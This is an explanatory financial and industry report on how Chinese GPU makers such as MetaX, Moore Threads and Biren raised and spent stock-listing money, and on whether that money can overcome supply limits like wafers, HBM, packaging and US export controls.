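# Whether stock-market money can buy Chinese GPU makers competitive AI compute

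## What do Chinese GPU makers make, and what must they buy?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, then found that the same design suits the arithmetic of artificial intelligence. Chips for training or running AI models are called AI accelerators, and GPUs are the best-known kind. The American company Nvidia leads the world market, but US export controls have kept its strongest products out of China since 2022. A group of young Chinese companies is trying to supply replacements.

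Between December 2025 and September 2026, five of these companies sold shares to the public in Shanghai or Hong Kong, raising billions of yuan. All five are fabless, meaning they design and sell chips but pay other firms to manufacture, package and test them. US controls limit which factories, memory makers and toolmakers may serve them, so whether the money can make them competitive depends a good deal on which of the things they need are for sale to them.

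### The five companies

- Zhang Jianzhong, a former head of Nvidia's China business, founded Moore Threads in Beijing in 2020, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025). It sells the MTT S5000 accelerator and whole computing clusters under the name Kuae, as Chi (2026), in *China’s ‘Nvidia alternative’ Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, reported.
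- MetaX, in Shanghai, is the work of veterans of AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and its C500 accelerator brought in most of its early revenue, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Chip Leaders Ride IPO Wave Amid Drive for Tech Self-Sufficiency* (2025). The successor, the C600, went into volume production in May 2026, by the account in MetaX's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the company's half-year report.
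- Biren, also in Shanghai, dates from 2019, and its founder Zhang Wen came from the presidency of the AI company SenseTime, according to Fortune's *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (2026). In 2022 it unveiled a chip, the BR100, that it claimed could match Nvidia's H100, as The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO* recalled.
- Iluvatar CoreX, a third Shanghai company, took in 946 million yuan in the first half of 2026, nearly three times its revenue of a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* (2026). Like Biren, it sold its shares in Hong Kong.
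- Enflame has the internet company Tencent behind it and is betting on specialisation, in the words of Peddie (2026), in *Enflame completes China’s four-dragons IPOs*. It had shipped about 160,000 units of its third-generation chip by the time it listed in September 2026, its chairperson said in remarks that Chi (2026), in *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies*, relayed.

### How a company without profits sells shares

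In December 2025, MetaX created 40.1 million new shares and sold them for cash, bringing its total to 400.1 million (MetaX, 2026). The buyers got about a tenth of the company, and MetaX raised money that it never has to repay or pay interest on.

When investors trade shares with each other after a listing, the company receives no money. The Standard reported that Moore Threads' shares rose by more than 400 percent on their first day, but none of that gain went to Moore Threads. A high share price helps a company only if it sells more shares. Moore Threads has announced plans for a second listing in Hong Kong, and MetaX has confidentially filed for one (Chan, 2026, *Chinese GPU start-up MetaX confidentially files for Hong Kong listing*).

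A bank would hesitate to lend to such firms. Over three years, Biren spent more than six times its revenue on research, according to Caixin's *Cash-Hungry China AI Companies Turn to Hong Kong Listings* (2025). Shareholders may accept years of losses in return for a share of any later profit, and both exchanges let loss-making firms list. Shanghai does so on its STAR Market, a board for technology companies. MetaX was unprofitable when it listed and remained so, losing 789 million yuan in 2025, according to the summary of its 2025 annual report (MetaX, 2026). Hong Kong has a separate set of rules for "specialist technology companies", Chapter 18C, and Biren listed under it in January 2026, according to its lawyers, Fangda Partners (2026).

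The losses have since shrunk. MetaX reported a net profit of 612 million yuan for the first half of 2026, but this included a gain of 887 million yuan on financial assets. Excluding such items, it lost 49 million yuan, so chips had not yet made the company profitable.

### From a design to a working cluster

MetaX designs its accelerators and writes the software for them. Other companies supply nearly everything physical, and MetaX's half-year report describes the process in enough detail to follow one accelerator through it.

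Chip design starts with the architecture, which sets how many calculating units the chip has, how they share memory and which instructions they carry out. MetaX's own engineers decide this, then do the detailed circuit design, checking and final layout. MetaX had 747 research staff at the end of June 2026, 106 more than a year before, and their pay equalled a little over half of the 525 million yuan it spent on research in the first half of the year. Money helps most directly at this stage, because a richer company can hire more engineers and run more projects at once, although that doesn't guarantee a good chip.

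Those engineers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software, which helps them turn a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors and test the design before it is manufactured. Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, called IP. MetaX designs its own core GPU blocks, but it lists EDA and IP among the inputs for which it is seeking Chinese suppliers. A fabless company can buy more licences as long as the vendor is free to sell them.

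The next step is tape-out, when the company sends the finished layout to a foundry, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs, for a first trial run. Volume production can follow if the chips work. Otherwise, the engineers look for the fault and revise the design, and the company pays for another attempt. MetaX got three GPUs through on the first try between 2020 and 2025. Money pays for extra attempts and helps a company survive a failed one, but it does much less to shorten the schedule. MetaX unveiled the C600 in July 2025. That October, Caixin's *China’s MetaX Wins IPO Nod as AI Chipmakers Race to Go Public* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the target for mass production, and the chip reached mass production in May 2026.

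For volume production the foundry prints the design, layer by layer, onto round silicon wafers. Each wafer carries many copies of the chip, some of them defective, and the share that works is the yield. MetaX buys wafers made to its order. How many it gets depends on what the foundry can produce at the right process node and how much of that output it will allot to MetaX. (A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres; a smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits.)

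A GPU maker can pay suppliers early to try to move up the queue. At the end of June 2026, MetaX had 2.2 billion yuan in prepayments outstanding, up from 0.8 billion six months before and well above its revenue for the half-year. It attributes the sum to advance orders for materials, and warns investors that the cash is at risk if suppliers deliver late or not at all. Prepaying can reserve a share of a supplier's output, but it increases that output only if the supplier decides to expand and can get the machines it needs.

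The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, does this with stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. MetaX designs the controller that manages this memory but has to buy the memory. With more money, it can buy more HBM only if a manufacturer has some to spare and is allowed to sell it to a Chinese customer.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory so closely that they work as one device. In CoWoS, a method from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, the packager mounts the chips side by side on a slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them, then fixes the assembly to a base. The method also lets a designer combine several chips into a device larger than a foundry could print in one piece. MetaX designs the package and pays specialist firms to do the joining and testing. It has approved, or is still trying out,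 advanced processes at several of these firms. That is a sensible use of cash because a second supplier protects MetaX if it loses the first, but the packagers still own the capacity.

What the company needs after the chip is packaged is easier to buy. Contract manufacturers mount the packaged chip on a circuit board that slots into a server. Some customers want only the boards. For those who want a complete system, MetaX also buys servers, storage and network equipment. These are more ordinary products that more firms can make, so they are the easiest to buy more of with extra money.

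This hardware is of little use without a software stack, the compilers, libraries and tools that let AI programs run on the chip. MetaX writes its own, called MXMACA. Developers wrote most AI software first for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so MetaX built MXMACA to run CUDA programs with few changes. MetaX says it supports more than 6,000 applications. A company can hire more programmers, much as it can hire more chip designers, but it can't hire all the world's AI developers, whose habits also matter.

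The last job is to connect the boards into a cluster that works as one large computer. MetaX reports a training run on about a thousand of its accelerators for a model with 128 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model). It reports a scaling efficiency of about 95 percent, which means that adding accelerators sped up the work almost in proportion. The cluster ran for more than 14 days without a failure. Moore Threads had built a cluster of 10,000 accelerators by the end of 2024, according to Caixin. Money can buy the equipment for a larger test, and engineers learn from running it, but they need the accelerators first.

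### What the Entity List takes off the market

Some of these companies cannot make some of these purchases at any price. The Entity List is a US government list of organisations to which nobody may supply controlled goods or technology without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023) added 13 Chinese entities on 17 October 2023, ten of which carry the name of Biren or Moore Threads. For these 13, the licence requirement covers every item subject to US export rules, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The committee in charge of the list can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, which makes it harder to get off the list than to be put on it.

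The part of the listing that hurts a fabless company most is Footnote 4, which extends the licence requirement to certain goods made outside the United States, including chips from foreign foundries that rely on American technology. Such a foundry needs a US licence before it may send chips to a listed company, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*. The Standard reported that Biren lost the use of TSMC's factories, and Caixin reported the same of Moore Threads.

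MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame do not appear in the 2023 rule. But MetaX's original foundry still stopped C500 orders in November 2024 after further US sanctions, according to Caixin. MetaX's way around the problem is the C600, which it designed for a wholly Chinese manufacturing process. The company still tells its shareholders that US policy restricts its access to advanced wafer manufacturing and materials, and that for some of what it buys, Chinese substitutes of equal quality are hard to find quickly.

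### What would count as competitive

Sales are a poor guide to the quality of Chinese GPUs, since a chip may sell out because it is good or because it is available. Biren's revenue rose nearly twentyfold in the first half of 2026, Yicai reported, but its customers could not freely choose Nvidia's best chips instead. Buyers used to ask Chinese chipmakers about the gap with Nvidia, but those questions lost their importance as US controls cut the supply of Nvidia's products, an analyst said in Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Firms MetaX, Moore Threads See IPO Plans Move Forward* (2025).

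"Competitive AI compute" therefore means here doing well on performance per accelerator, cost per unit of useful work, and the number of accelerators that can be delivered, regardless of revenue.

Performance per accelerator covers how fast one device calculates, how much memory it has and how quickly it can reach that memory. Caixin put the calculating speed of MetaX's Chinese rivals at roughly 100 to 300 teraflops (trillions of operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, and Nvidia's at 300 to 2,000.

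Cost per unit of useful work is everything the owner pays, including electricity and engineers' time, divided by the useful work the machines do. A chip that costs half as much to own and run as a rival but does a third of the work costs 50 percent more per unit of work. Much of the difference in cost per unit arises outside the chip, in the links between accelerators and in the software. For this reason, as Li (2026) argued in *Beyond H100*, matching a high-end accelerator is no longer enough for Chinese vendors.

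The number of accelerators a maker can deliver is the simplest test, and perhaps the easiest to overlook when a new chip is announced. A chip equal to Nvidia's best would add little to China's supply if its maker could deliver only a few thousand. Improving performance can also reduce the number delivered, because a larger chip with more memory uses more wafer area and HBM.

What sets the number is the binding limit, the input that runs out first. Suppose a GPU maker can obtain the following in one quarter (the figures are invented):

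| Input | Supply | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1,000 wafers, 60 chips on each, 50 percent yield | 30,000 accelerators |
| HBM | 120,000 stacks, six per accelerator | 20,000 accelerators |
| Advanced packaging | Capacity for 25,000 devices | 25,000 accelerators |

The company can deliver only 20,000 accelerators because that is all it has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for. If it spends its share-sale money on twice as many wafers, it still delivers 20,000 and has 40,000 processors left over. If it instead finds 50 percent more HBM, it has memory for 30,000 accelerators but can package only 25,000, so output rises by only a quarter.

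Research money can also help by paying for a redesign that needs four memory stacks per accelerator instead of six. The original 120,000 stacks would then be enough for 30,000 accelerators, but packaging would again limit output to 25,000. Each accelerator would also have a third less memory, so the company would be giving up some performance per device to make more of them.

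## What was the money raised for, and where has it gone?

A company that sells new shares tells buyers how it will spend their money, and later reports how much it has spent on each purpose. Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren have reported their spending up to 30 June 2026. Their first share sales raised about 17 billion yuan in total after the costs of the sales, and by that date they had used roughly a quarter of it. Enflame listed too late for a mid-year comparison.

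That looks slow for companies that had told investors they needed the cash, but it doesn't necessarily mean money wasn't what they lacked. The unspent part came with conditions on its use, and while it sat in the bank they were paying out large sums from other sources.

### What the companies promised

The companies' plans for the money differ more than their similar products would suggest. The figures below come from MetaX, from Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and, for most of the Moore Threads entries, from *摩尔线程中报增收减亏，A股上市8个月后启动赴港上市* (魏, 2026), a Yicai article on the company's half-year results.

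| Share sale | Net proceeds | Stated uses |
|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads, Shanghai listing, December 2025 | 7,576 million yuan | AI chip, about 2,360 million; graphics chip, about 2,350 million; system-on-chip, about 1,870 million; working capital, 1,006 million |
| MetaX, Shanghai listing, December 2025 | 3,899 million yuan | General-purpose GPUs, 2,459 million; GPU for running finished models, 453 million; research on GPUs for new fields, 987 million |
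| Biren, Hong Kong listing, January 2026 | HK$6,204 million (5,631 million yuan) | Chips, 32%; other hardware built on them, 13%; software, 40%; commercialisation, 5%; working capital, 10% |
| Biren, further sale in Hong Kong, July 2026 | HK$7,038 million | Commercialising and producing next-generation products, 60%; research on new technologies, 20%; investments and acquisitions, 10%; working capital, 10% |

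Working capital is the money a business uses to pay suppliers and staff in the months before customers pay their bills.

Moore Threads originally planned to spend about 8 billion yuan, slightly more than the table shows, with about 2.5 billion for the AI chip, 2.5 billion for the graphics chip, 2 billion for the system-on-chip and 1 billion for working capital. It raised almost exactly 8 billion by selling 70 million shares at 114.28 yuan each, but the costs of the sale had to come out of that. Judging by the spending rates in the Yicai article, the company cut each chip project's budget by more than 100 million yuan and left working capital unchanged.

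Moore Threads raised 7.6 billion yuan, but only about 31 percent of it is for a chip designed mainly to train and run AI models. The company sells its current system-on-chip, which combines several kinds of processor on one piece of silicon, inside a laptop, a home device and a module for use outside data centres, according to 高 (2026), in *摩尔线程：上半年营收激增147%，净亏损大幅收窄，筹划发行H股赴港上市*. All the company's chips share a common architecture, so work on one may well help the others, but the money is not all for data-centre accelerators.

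MetaX plans to spend nearly two-thirds of the money it raised on general-purpose GPUs, with 841 million yuan for the second generation and 1,618 million for the third. The plan allocates nothing to working capital, so MetaX has to pay for most of its routine wafer and memory orders with other funds.

Biren allocated almost as much of its listing money to software as to hardware. Half of the software money was for improving each part of its platform, and the rest was split evenly between supporting more AI models and building the tools its own programmers use. Only 5 percent of the listing money was for commercialisation, which looks odd because Biren allocated 60 percent to it in its next share sale six months later.

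### What they had spent by the end of June 2026

Biren reports in Hong Kong dollars, each worth about 0.91 yuan at the rate it used for its listing. As before, the Moore Threads budgets for individual chips are inferred from its spending rates.

| Company | Purpose | Budget | Used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads (million yuan) | AI chip | 2,360 | 527 | 22% |
| | Graphics chip | 2,350 | 520 | 22% |
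| | System-on-chip | 1,870 | 156 | 8% |
| | Working capital | 1,006 | 780 | 77% |
| MetaX (million yuan) | General-purpose GPUs | 2,459 | 439 | 18% |
| | GPU for running finished models | 453 | 0.2 | 0.05% |
| | Research for new fields | 987 | 0 | 0% |
| Biren (HK$ million) | Chips | 1,985 | 1,248 | 63% |
| | Other hardware | 807 | 48 | 6% |
| | Software | 2,481 | 157 | 6% |
| | Commercialisation | 310 | 13 | 4% |
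| | Working capital | 620 | 454 | 73% |

Overall, Biren had used 31 percent of its listing money, Moore Threads 26 percent and MetaX 11 percent. Biren and Moore Threads, the two companies that had set money aside for working capital, spent that portion fastest, each using about three-quarters of it within seven months. Moore Threads used it mainly to repay loans, according to 魏. Biren's working capital covers payments to suppliers and everyday running costs.

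Biren also spent its chip money quickly. In six months it used HK$1,248 million, nearly two-thirds of the chip budget, and had HK$737 million left. The company expects to have used all its listing money by the end of 2029, but at the same pace the chip budget would run out by about the middle of October 2026. Biren may well have slowed down since, because spending on a chip is uneven, with large bills around a tape-out.

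By contrast, Biren was spending its software money so slowly that, at the pace of the first half of 2026, it would need more than seven further years to use up what remained, well past its own deadline. Much of the cost of software is salaries, and a company can't hire and train several years' worth of programmers at once. Biren's software budget equaled about two and a half years' pay for its entire workforce of 910 people. The company can also spend the money on computers and outside services, but in mid-2026 it was a long way from needing all of it.

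Biren's budget labels are only a rough guide to what its listing money bought. It charged HK$1,453 million (about 1.3 billion yuan) of that money to research and development, but its accounts for the same six months show research and development expenses of only 804 million yuan. At least half a billion yuan therefore went on things that Biren did not count as research expenses in that period. Advance payments are a likely explanation, because they become an expense only when the goods or services arrive, and Biren's rose by more than a billion yuan over the same months. Biren may also have bought equipment or settled older bills.

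MetaX, by contrast, spent 525 million yuan on research in the first half of 2026 but drew only 178 million from its listing money, so other cash paid for at least 66% of the research. Part of the reason is that its board decided in December 2025 to let the company pay project costs from its ordinary funds first and reimburse itself from the listing money later, in batches. The amount it reports as used therefore lags behind its actual spending.

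Of the 439 million yuan MetaX had used, 260 million repaid it for development done before the listing, leaving about 180 million for newer work. The company did not report any delay. Its general-purpose GPU project is due in December 2027, the GPU for running finished models in December 2028 and the research for new fields in December 2029. At an even pace over the two years from the listing, MetaX would have spent about 27 percent of the general-purpose GPU money by the end of June. It had spent 18 percent, which is somewhat behind that pace but does not suggest the project has stalled. It had barely begun to spend the money for the two later projects.

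### The money in the bank

Moore Threads listed on 5 December 2025. A week later, it announced that it might put up to 7.5 billion yuan of idle proceeds, 99 percent of what it had just raised, into cash management (Zhitong Finance, 2025). It could do this for 12 months, reinvesting the money within that limit as each deposit or product matured.

This looked bad because investors had just put in billions for chips that China was said to need urgently, and Moore Threads' first major announcement about the money concerned how to earn interest on it. According to 外汇交易员 (2025), a financial commentator, the company replied that it was funding the projects in phases and that investing temporarily idle money would raise returns without affecting the original plan.

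The reply is reasonable. A company can't sensibly spend four years of engineers' salaries at once, and the money would earn less in a current account. The 7.5 billion yuan was also a ceiling, not the amount Moore Threads would keep idle all year. By the end of June the company had used nearly 2 billion yuan, so at most about 5.6 billion of the original proceeds could still have been unspent. But the reply doesn't explain why the company needed to raise the full amount at the start, when it would need much of it only later. The most likely reason is that investors' demand for shares changes, and a company that waits until it needs the money may not find buyers.

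MetaX's board allowed the company to put up to 2.9 billion yuan into cash-management products that protect the original sum and last no more than a year. At the end of June it had 2.2 billion yuan in seven such products and another 1.27 billion in its project accounts. The largest product was a 600 million yuan certificate of deposit paying 1.4 percent a year. The other six were structured deposits, whose interest rates depend on a market price and could range from 0.7 to 2.15 percent.

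At those rates MetaX would earn roughly 35 million yuan a year on the 2.2 billion. It spends about that much on research every 12 days, so the interest has little effect on the company's prospects. The products were all due to mature well before the first project deadline, the certificate of deposit in February 2027 and the rest by October 2026.

### Where cash went outside the projects

Spending on earmarked projects is only part of what these companies paid out. For the rest, the most useful figure is operating cash flow, which is the cash a company receives from customers minus what it pays suppliers, staff and the tax office in its day-to-day business.

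A company's cash flow can look very different from its profit. If a GPU maker pays 100 million yuan for wafers in March and sells the finished accelerators in October, the cash leaves in March, but the cost reduces profit only in October. A company that is growing fast and ordering early can therefore nearly break even while its bank balance falls steeply.

Moore Threads lost only 12 million yuan in the first half of 2026, but its operations used 2,169 million yuan of cash, up from 1,164 million a year earlier. MetaX reported a profit thanks to gains on financial assets, but its operations used 1,297 million yuan of cash, up from 883 million. The company attributed the increase to a large rise in payments for goods and services.

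| | Moore Threads | MetaX | Biren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash outflow, first half of 2026 | 2,169 million yuan | 1,297 million yuan | – |
| Prepayments, 30 June 2026 | 1,344 million yuan | 2.2 billion yuan | 1,534 million yuan |
| Inventories, 30 June 2026 | 3,550 million yuan | – | 1,215 million yuan |

At the end of June, the three companies together had about 5.1 billion yuan in prepayments to suppliers, more than the 4.2 billion they had used for all purposes from their IPO proceeds. The two totals overlap, since some of the IPO money probably paid for some of the prepayments.

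Biren's prepayments more than tripled in six months, from 465 million yuan to 1,534 million, and its inventories rose by 28 percent. Together, the increases came to 1,335 million yuan, slightly more than Biren's revenue for the period. Customers were also slow to pay. They owed Biren 1,117 million yuan at the end of June, twice as much as at the start of the year, and by late August Biren had collected less than a quarter of that.

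At Moore Threads, inventories rose even faster, from 1,332 million yuan to 3,550 million, and made up a fifth of the company's assets. According to 高, the company said it had adjusted its supply strategy because of changes in its environment and in policy. It was building up stocks to meet demand and keep supply stable, and paying suppliers part of the price in advance, which it described as normal in the industry.

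The DoNews columnist 张 (2026), in *摩尔线程首份半年报*, takes the more favourable of two views of the outflow. Moore Threads received 1,526 million yuan from customers in the half-year, about five times as much as a year earlier, and paid 2,848 million for purchases. On this view, the company has spent the cash on chips and parts while rivals compete for the limited output of Chinese foundries, and will recover it when it delivers the products. Some of the cash will be lost if demand drops or a newer chip makes the stock obsolete.

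The quarterly figures give this reading some support. Operations used 1,487 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to Moore Threads' first-quarter report (2026). That leaves about 680 million for the second quarter, even though inventories grew by another 1,355 million in that quarter. Plausibly, goods the company had already paid for began to arrive, which would move money from prepayments to inventories without using more cash.

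But the outflow began before the stockpiling. *摩尔线程为何着急要上港股* (Huxiu, 2026), a critical article on Moore Threads' finances, reports that the company's operations used 1,490 million yuan in 2022, 1,158 million in 2023, 1,955 million in 2024 and 2,956 million in 2025. That is 7.56 billion yuan in four years, almost exactly what the company received from its listing. At the early 2026 rate, the listing money would cover about 21 months of outflow if Moore Threads could spend all of it on operations.

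Losses on inventory have been small so far. Moore Threads wrote off 39 million yuan in the half-year, mainly on inventory and the costs of fulfilling contracts, which is about 1 percent of its 3.55 billion yuan of inventory. The greater risk comes when its next generation of chips arrives, because that inventory was about twice its revenue for the half-year.

### Biren goes back for more

On 8 July 2026, six months after its listing, Biren completed a placing, a sale of new shares to a small group of chosen investors. It sold 153 million shares at HK$46.20 each and raised HK$7,038 million after costs. Cambricon, an older Chinese AI chip designer, raised 3.95 billion yuan after costs from selected investors in 2025, according to its own report on the proceeds (寒武纪, *关于公司2025年度募集资金存放、管理与实际使用情况的专项报告*, 2026).

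Biren raised more by selling new shares after its listing than it had at the listing itself, when it sold more than twice as many at HK$19.60 each. So Biren itself gained from the rise in its share price. The new shares made up 5.9 percent of the enlarged company. The later sale also cost less, at about HK$31 million, against more than HK$200 million for the listing.

Biren's stated plans for the money changed a good deal in those six months. It had set aside HK$310 million of the listing money for commercialisation. It set aside nearly 14 times as much of the placing money, HK$4,223 million, to commercialise and produce its next generation of products, and planned to use all of that by the end of 2027. Another 20 percent of the placing money was for research on new technologies, to be used by the end of 2028. There was no separate budget for software.

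Biren still had HK$4,284 million of its listing proceeds when it went back to investors for a placing, but more than half of that was set aside for software. Only HK$166 million was left for working capital and HK$297 million for commercialisation, while prepayments to suppliers alone had just grown by the equivalent of about HK$1.2 billion. If Biren kept to its plan, those two budgets would not have covered another half-year of similar spending.

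Biren Technology said the placing was meant to strengthen its purchasing power and make its supply chain more resilient. Its plan for the new money fits that aim. The plan also fits the company's stage at the time, when it was about to put a new product line into production and had large orders of wafers, memory and packaging to pay for.

### Does unspent money mean there is enough money?

The three companies had about 13 billion yuan of listing money left at the end of June 2026. This unspent money is poor evidence that they had more cash than they could use, or that any shortage of Chinese accelerators has causes other than a lack of money, though both may be true.

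Some of the money is unspent because the projects it was raised for still have years to run. MetaX's three projects finish in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and Biren gave itself until the end of 2029. A large balance now doesn't mean the companies have money to spare, since they will need it for later stages of the work.

Under the rules on its listing proceeds, MetaX cannot simply use the 987 million yuan set aside for research on new fields to order more wafers for the C600. The company keeps the proceeds in five special accounts at four banks, under agreements that also involve Huatai United, the securities firm that sponsored its listing. Each withdrawal needs internal approval, and Huatai United can inspect the spending at any time.

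The restrictions on spending the proceeds have exceptions. Shanghai-listed companies report separately whether they have temporarily lent idle proceeds to their own working capital and whether they have changed a project's purpose. MetaX reported doing neither. But it also used a third exception, reimbursement, to pay itself back 260 million yuan for earlier development. That money became ordinary cash, which MetaX could spend on anything, including prepayments.

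The earmarks constrain a company even if it can always reimburse itself, because it can release the listing money only as fast as it spends on qualifying research. Even if all of MetaX's research spending in the half-year had qualified, the listing money could have covered only about 40 percent of its operating outflow.

At the end of June, Moore Threads was paying interest on more than 3 billion yuan of debt while up to 5.6 billion yuan of its listing money remained unspent. It had 443 million yuan of short-term loans, 2,825 million of long-term loans and 240 million of long-term liabilities due within a year. 魏 reported that its financing costs had risen by 58 percent, mainly because it had borrowed more. A company free to use all its cash would probably have paid off some of those loans, but Moore Threads had only about 226 million yuan left in the budget it could use for that.

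However, neither Biren nor MetaX was about to run out of money in the summer of 2026. Biren had 6,147 million yuan in cash, deposits and similar holdings at the end of June, and only about 63 percent of it was unspent listing money. That left more than 2 billion yuan it could use freely, before the placing added several billion more. MetaX had total assets of 14.7 billion yuan, nearly four times what its listing had raised, though some of them, such as prepayments and financial investments, couldn't be spent quickly.

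The companies were short of cash they could hand to suppliers at short notice, while money for software was comparatively plentiful. The budgets that could pay suppliers or lenders ran out first, and the largest item in Biren's new plan was for bringing its next products to market. The companies had planned their listings mainly to fund chip design, then found that making the chips in volume took more cash than they had allowed for.

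MetaX's and Moore Threads' plans to sell shares in Hong Kong are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. MetaX announced its plan in June 2026. Its board and shareholders had approved the sale by the end of August, but regulators in mainland China and Hong Kong had not. The shareholders' approval lasts 24 months. Moore Threads announced its plan on 9 August with its board's approval, but still needed approval from its shareholders, China's securities regulator and the Hong Kong authorities, and had not settled the details.

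Both companies presented these plans as part of an international strategy, and Moore Threads also mentioned attracting research and management staff. Huxiu pointed out that Moore Threads' foreign sales were 0.13 percent of revenue in 2025 and zero in the first half of 2026, which gives reason to doubt the international explanation. The article suggests other motives: Moore Threads does not yet generate its own cash, it wants to raise more before enthusiasm for AI chips fades, and its early investors want a way to sell.

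If Moore Threads is selling shares because it needs the cash, a lack of money is still limiting it. If it is selling because the price is good, it may simply be storing money it can't yet use, as it did in December 2025. Both explanations are plausible, because its operations use more cash than they bring in, but it has yet to spend 5.6 billion yuan. When Moore Threads publishes the split between research and working capital in its Hong Kong plan, that should help show which explanation is right.

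## Can research money close the gap in chip design?

Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren raised enough in their listings to fund about four years of research at their early-2026 rate of spending. The money can narrow the gap with Nvidia in chip design by paying for more engineers and more attempts. But a new accelerator takes two to three years to reach volume production, so the first ones designed mainly with listing money should arrive around 2028.

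Design was also probably never the main thing missing. Biren unveiled the BR100, which it claimed matched Nvidia's H100, more than three years before its listing, but then lost access to TSMC's factories. In August 2026, four years after the BR100, Biren had still not launched its next generation, which it described as on track.

### What a new accelerator costs

A little over half of MetaX's research spending goes to staff pay. In the first half of 2026, the remaining 240 million yuan (about $36 million) had to cover the other costs of six projects, including design software, licensed circuit blocks, testing and trial manufacture.

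Much of the testing happens before the chip is made. Engineers can load a design onto an emulator, a machine built from reprogrammable chips that behaves like the unfinished GPU but runs far more slowly. They use it to look for faults and start writing software. Emulators are expensive, but a fault found in the finished chip costs much more.

That is because of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. An advanced chip needs dozens of them, and a full set costs millions of dollars. If the trial chips don't work, the company may have to replace a few masks or the whole set, then wait months for new wafers.

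MetaX's project budgets give a good idea of the total cost. The figures are from its half-year report and are in millions of yuan.

| Project | Planned total | Spent by June 2026 | Spent in first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation training GPU (C500), upgrades | – | 1,861 | 179 |
| Second-generation GPU (C600) | 1,370 | 589 | 164 |
| Third-generation GPU | 2,040 | 352 | 144 |
| Graphics GPU | 1,100 | 652 | 11 |
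| New GPU for running finished models | 578 | 27 | 27 |
| First-generation GPU for running models, upgrades | – | 220 | 0.2 |

Under this plan, the C600 will cost about $200 million and its successor about $300 million. But MetaX had spent only 43 percent of the C600's budget when the chip reached volume production. The rest is for improving the chip after launch. The C600 also builds heavily on the C500, on which MetaX has spent more than three times as much so far.

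In the first half of 2026, MetaX's largest research expense was still the C500, a chip that had gone into production two years earlier. The company spent about a third of its research money updating the C500 and adapting it to customers' needs, and only 27 percent on its third generation of chips. Only part of a bigger research budget would therefore go toward catching up with Nvidia.

These costs hardly change with the number of chips sold, which puts a small company at a disadvantage. The planned design cost would come to 68,500 yuan per chip if MetaX sold 20,000 C600s, and 6,850 yuan if it sold 200,000. Nvidia sells far more chips than that, so it can spend many times as much on a design and still pay less per chip.

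### From first design to volume production

MetaX's team, mostly former AMD engineers, formed in September 2020, according to TrendForce's *China’s GPU IPO Wave Intensifies*. The company's first chip, the N100, went into volume production in April 2023 and the C500 in February 2024. The C600 reached that stage 27 months later, in May 2026, ten months after MetaX unveiled it.

That was a little later than MetaX's first target, but it met the target TrendForce was reporting by December 2025, which was the first half of the year. The chip passed a state security and reliability evaluation, which should help MetaX sell it to government customers. According to Chi, the company said in June that volume sales had begun.

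According to MetaX, the C600 computes considerably faster than the C500 and supports new number formats. But the company considers the all-Chinese manufacturing process its greatest achievement. Some of the research money from those two years therefore went into replacing the foundry that had stopped C500 orders, work that Nvidia's engineers didn't have to do.

The third generation, expected to be called the C700, was still in development in mid-2026, and MetaX had spent 17 percent of the chip's budget. If the chip reaches production after the same share of spending as the C600, it needs about 525 million yuan more. At the pace of early 2026, MetaX would take until spring 2028 to spend that much, but the listing project that includes the chip is due in December 2027. MetaX could still meet the deadline, because it has the money to go faster and spending usually jumps around a tape-out.

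Moore Threads unveiled Huagang, its fifth chip architecture, two weeks after its listing in December 2025. The company plans two Huagang chips, Huashan for AI and Lushan for graphics, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads unveils new Huagang GPU architecture at MUSA developer conference* (2025). If Huashan had followed the C600's timetable, it would have entered volume production around October 2026. On 1 December, founder Zhang Jianzhong still expected to launch the first Huagang product by the end of the year, according to IT之家's *摩尔线程张建中：预计年内推出基于“花港”架构的全功能GPU产品* (2026). He called it a "full-function GPU", a term the company uses for all its GPUs, so it could be either chip.

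For now, Moore Threads depends on its older MTT S5000 GPU. On 6 December it announced that it had delivered 20,000 S5000s for a single cluster, its largest delivery so far (张, 2026, *利好！国产GPU龙头摩尔线程，20000卡全功能GPU产品交付，将主要用于大模型训练*). The cluster is switched on and will mainly train large models.

Biren will build its next generation of chips from chiplets, small pieces of silicon that work together as one processor. The company plans to combine them differently for training models, running models in data centres and use in smaller machines. This lowers design costs because one tested chiplet can go into several products.

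Except for MetaX's third generation, the companies did most of the design work on these chips before they listed. So however Huashan turns out, it will be weak evidence of what Moore Threads can do with 7.6 billion yuan.

### How the new chips compare with Nvidia's

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with US export limits. In December 2025 the US government said it would also allow sales of the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, and the B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell. Nvidia lists the three chips' specifications as follows, with speeds in teraflops.

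| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 W |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | about 2,250 | about 4,500 | up to 192 GB | about 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 1,000 W |

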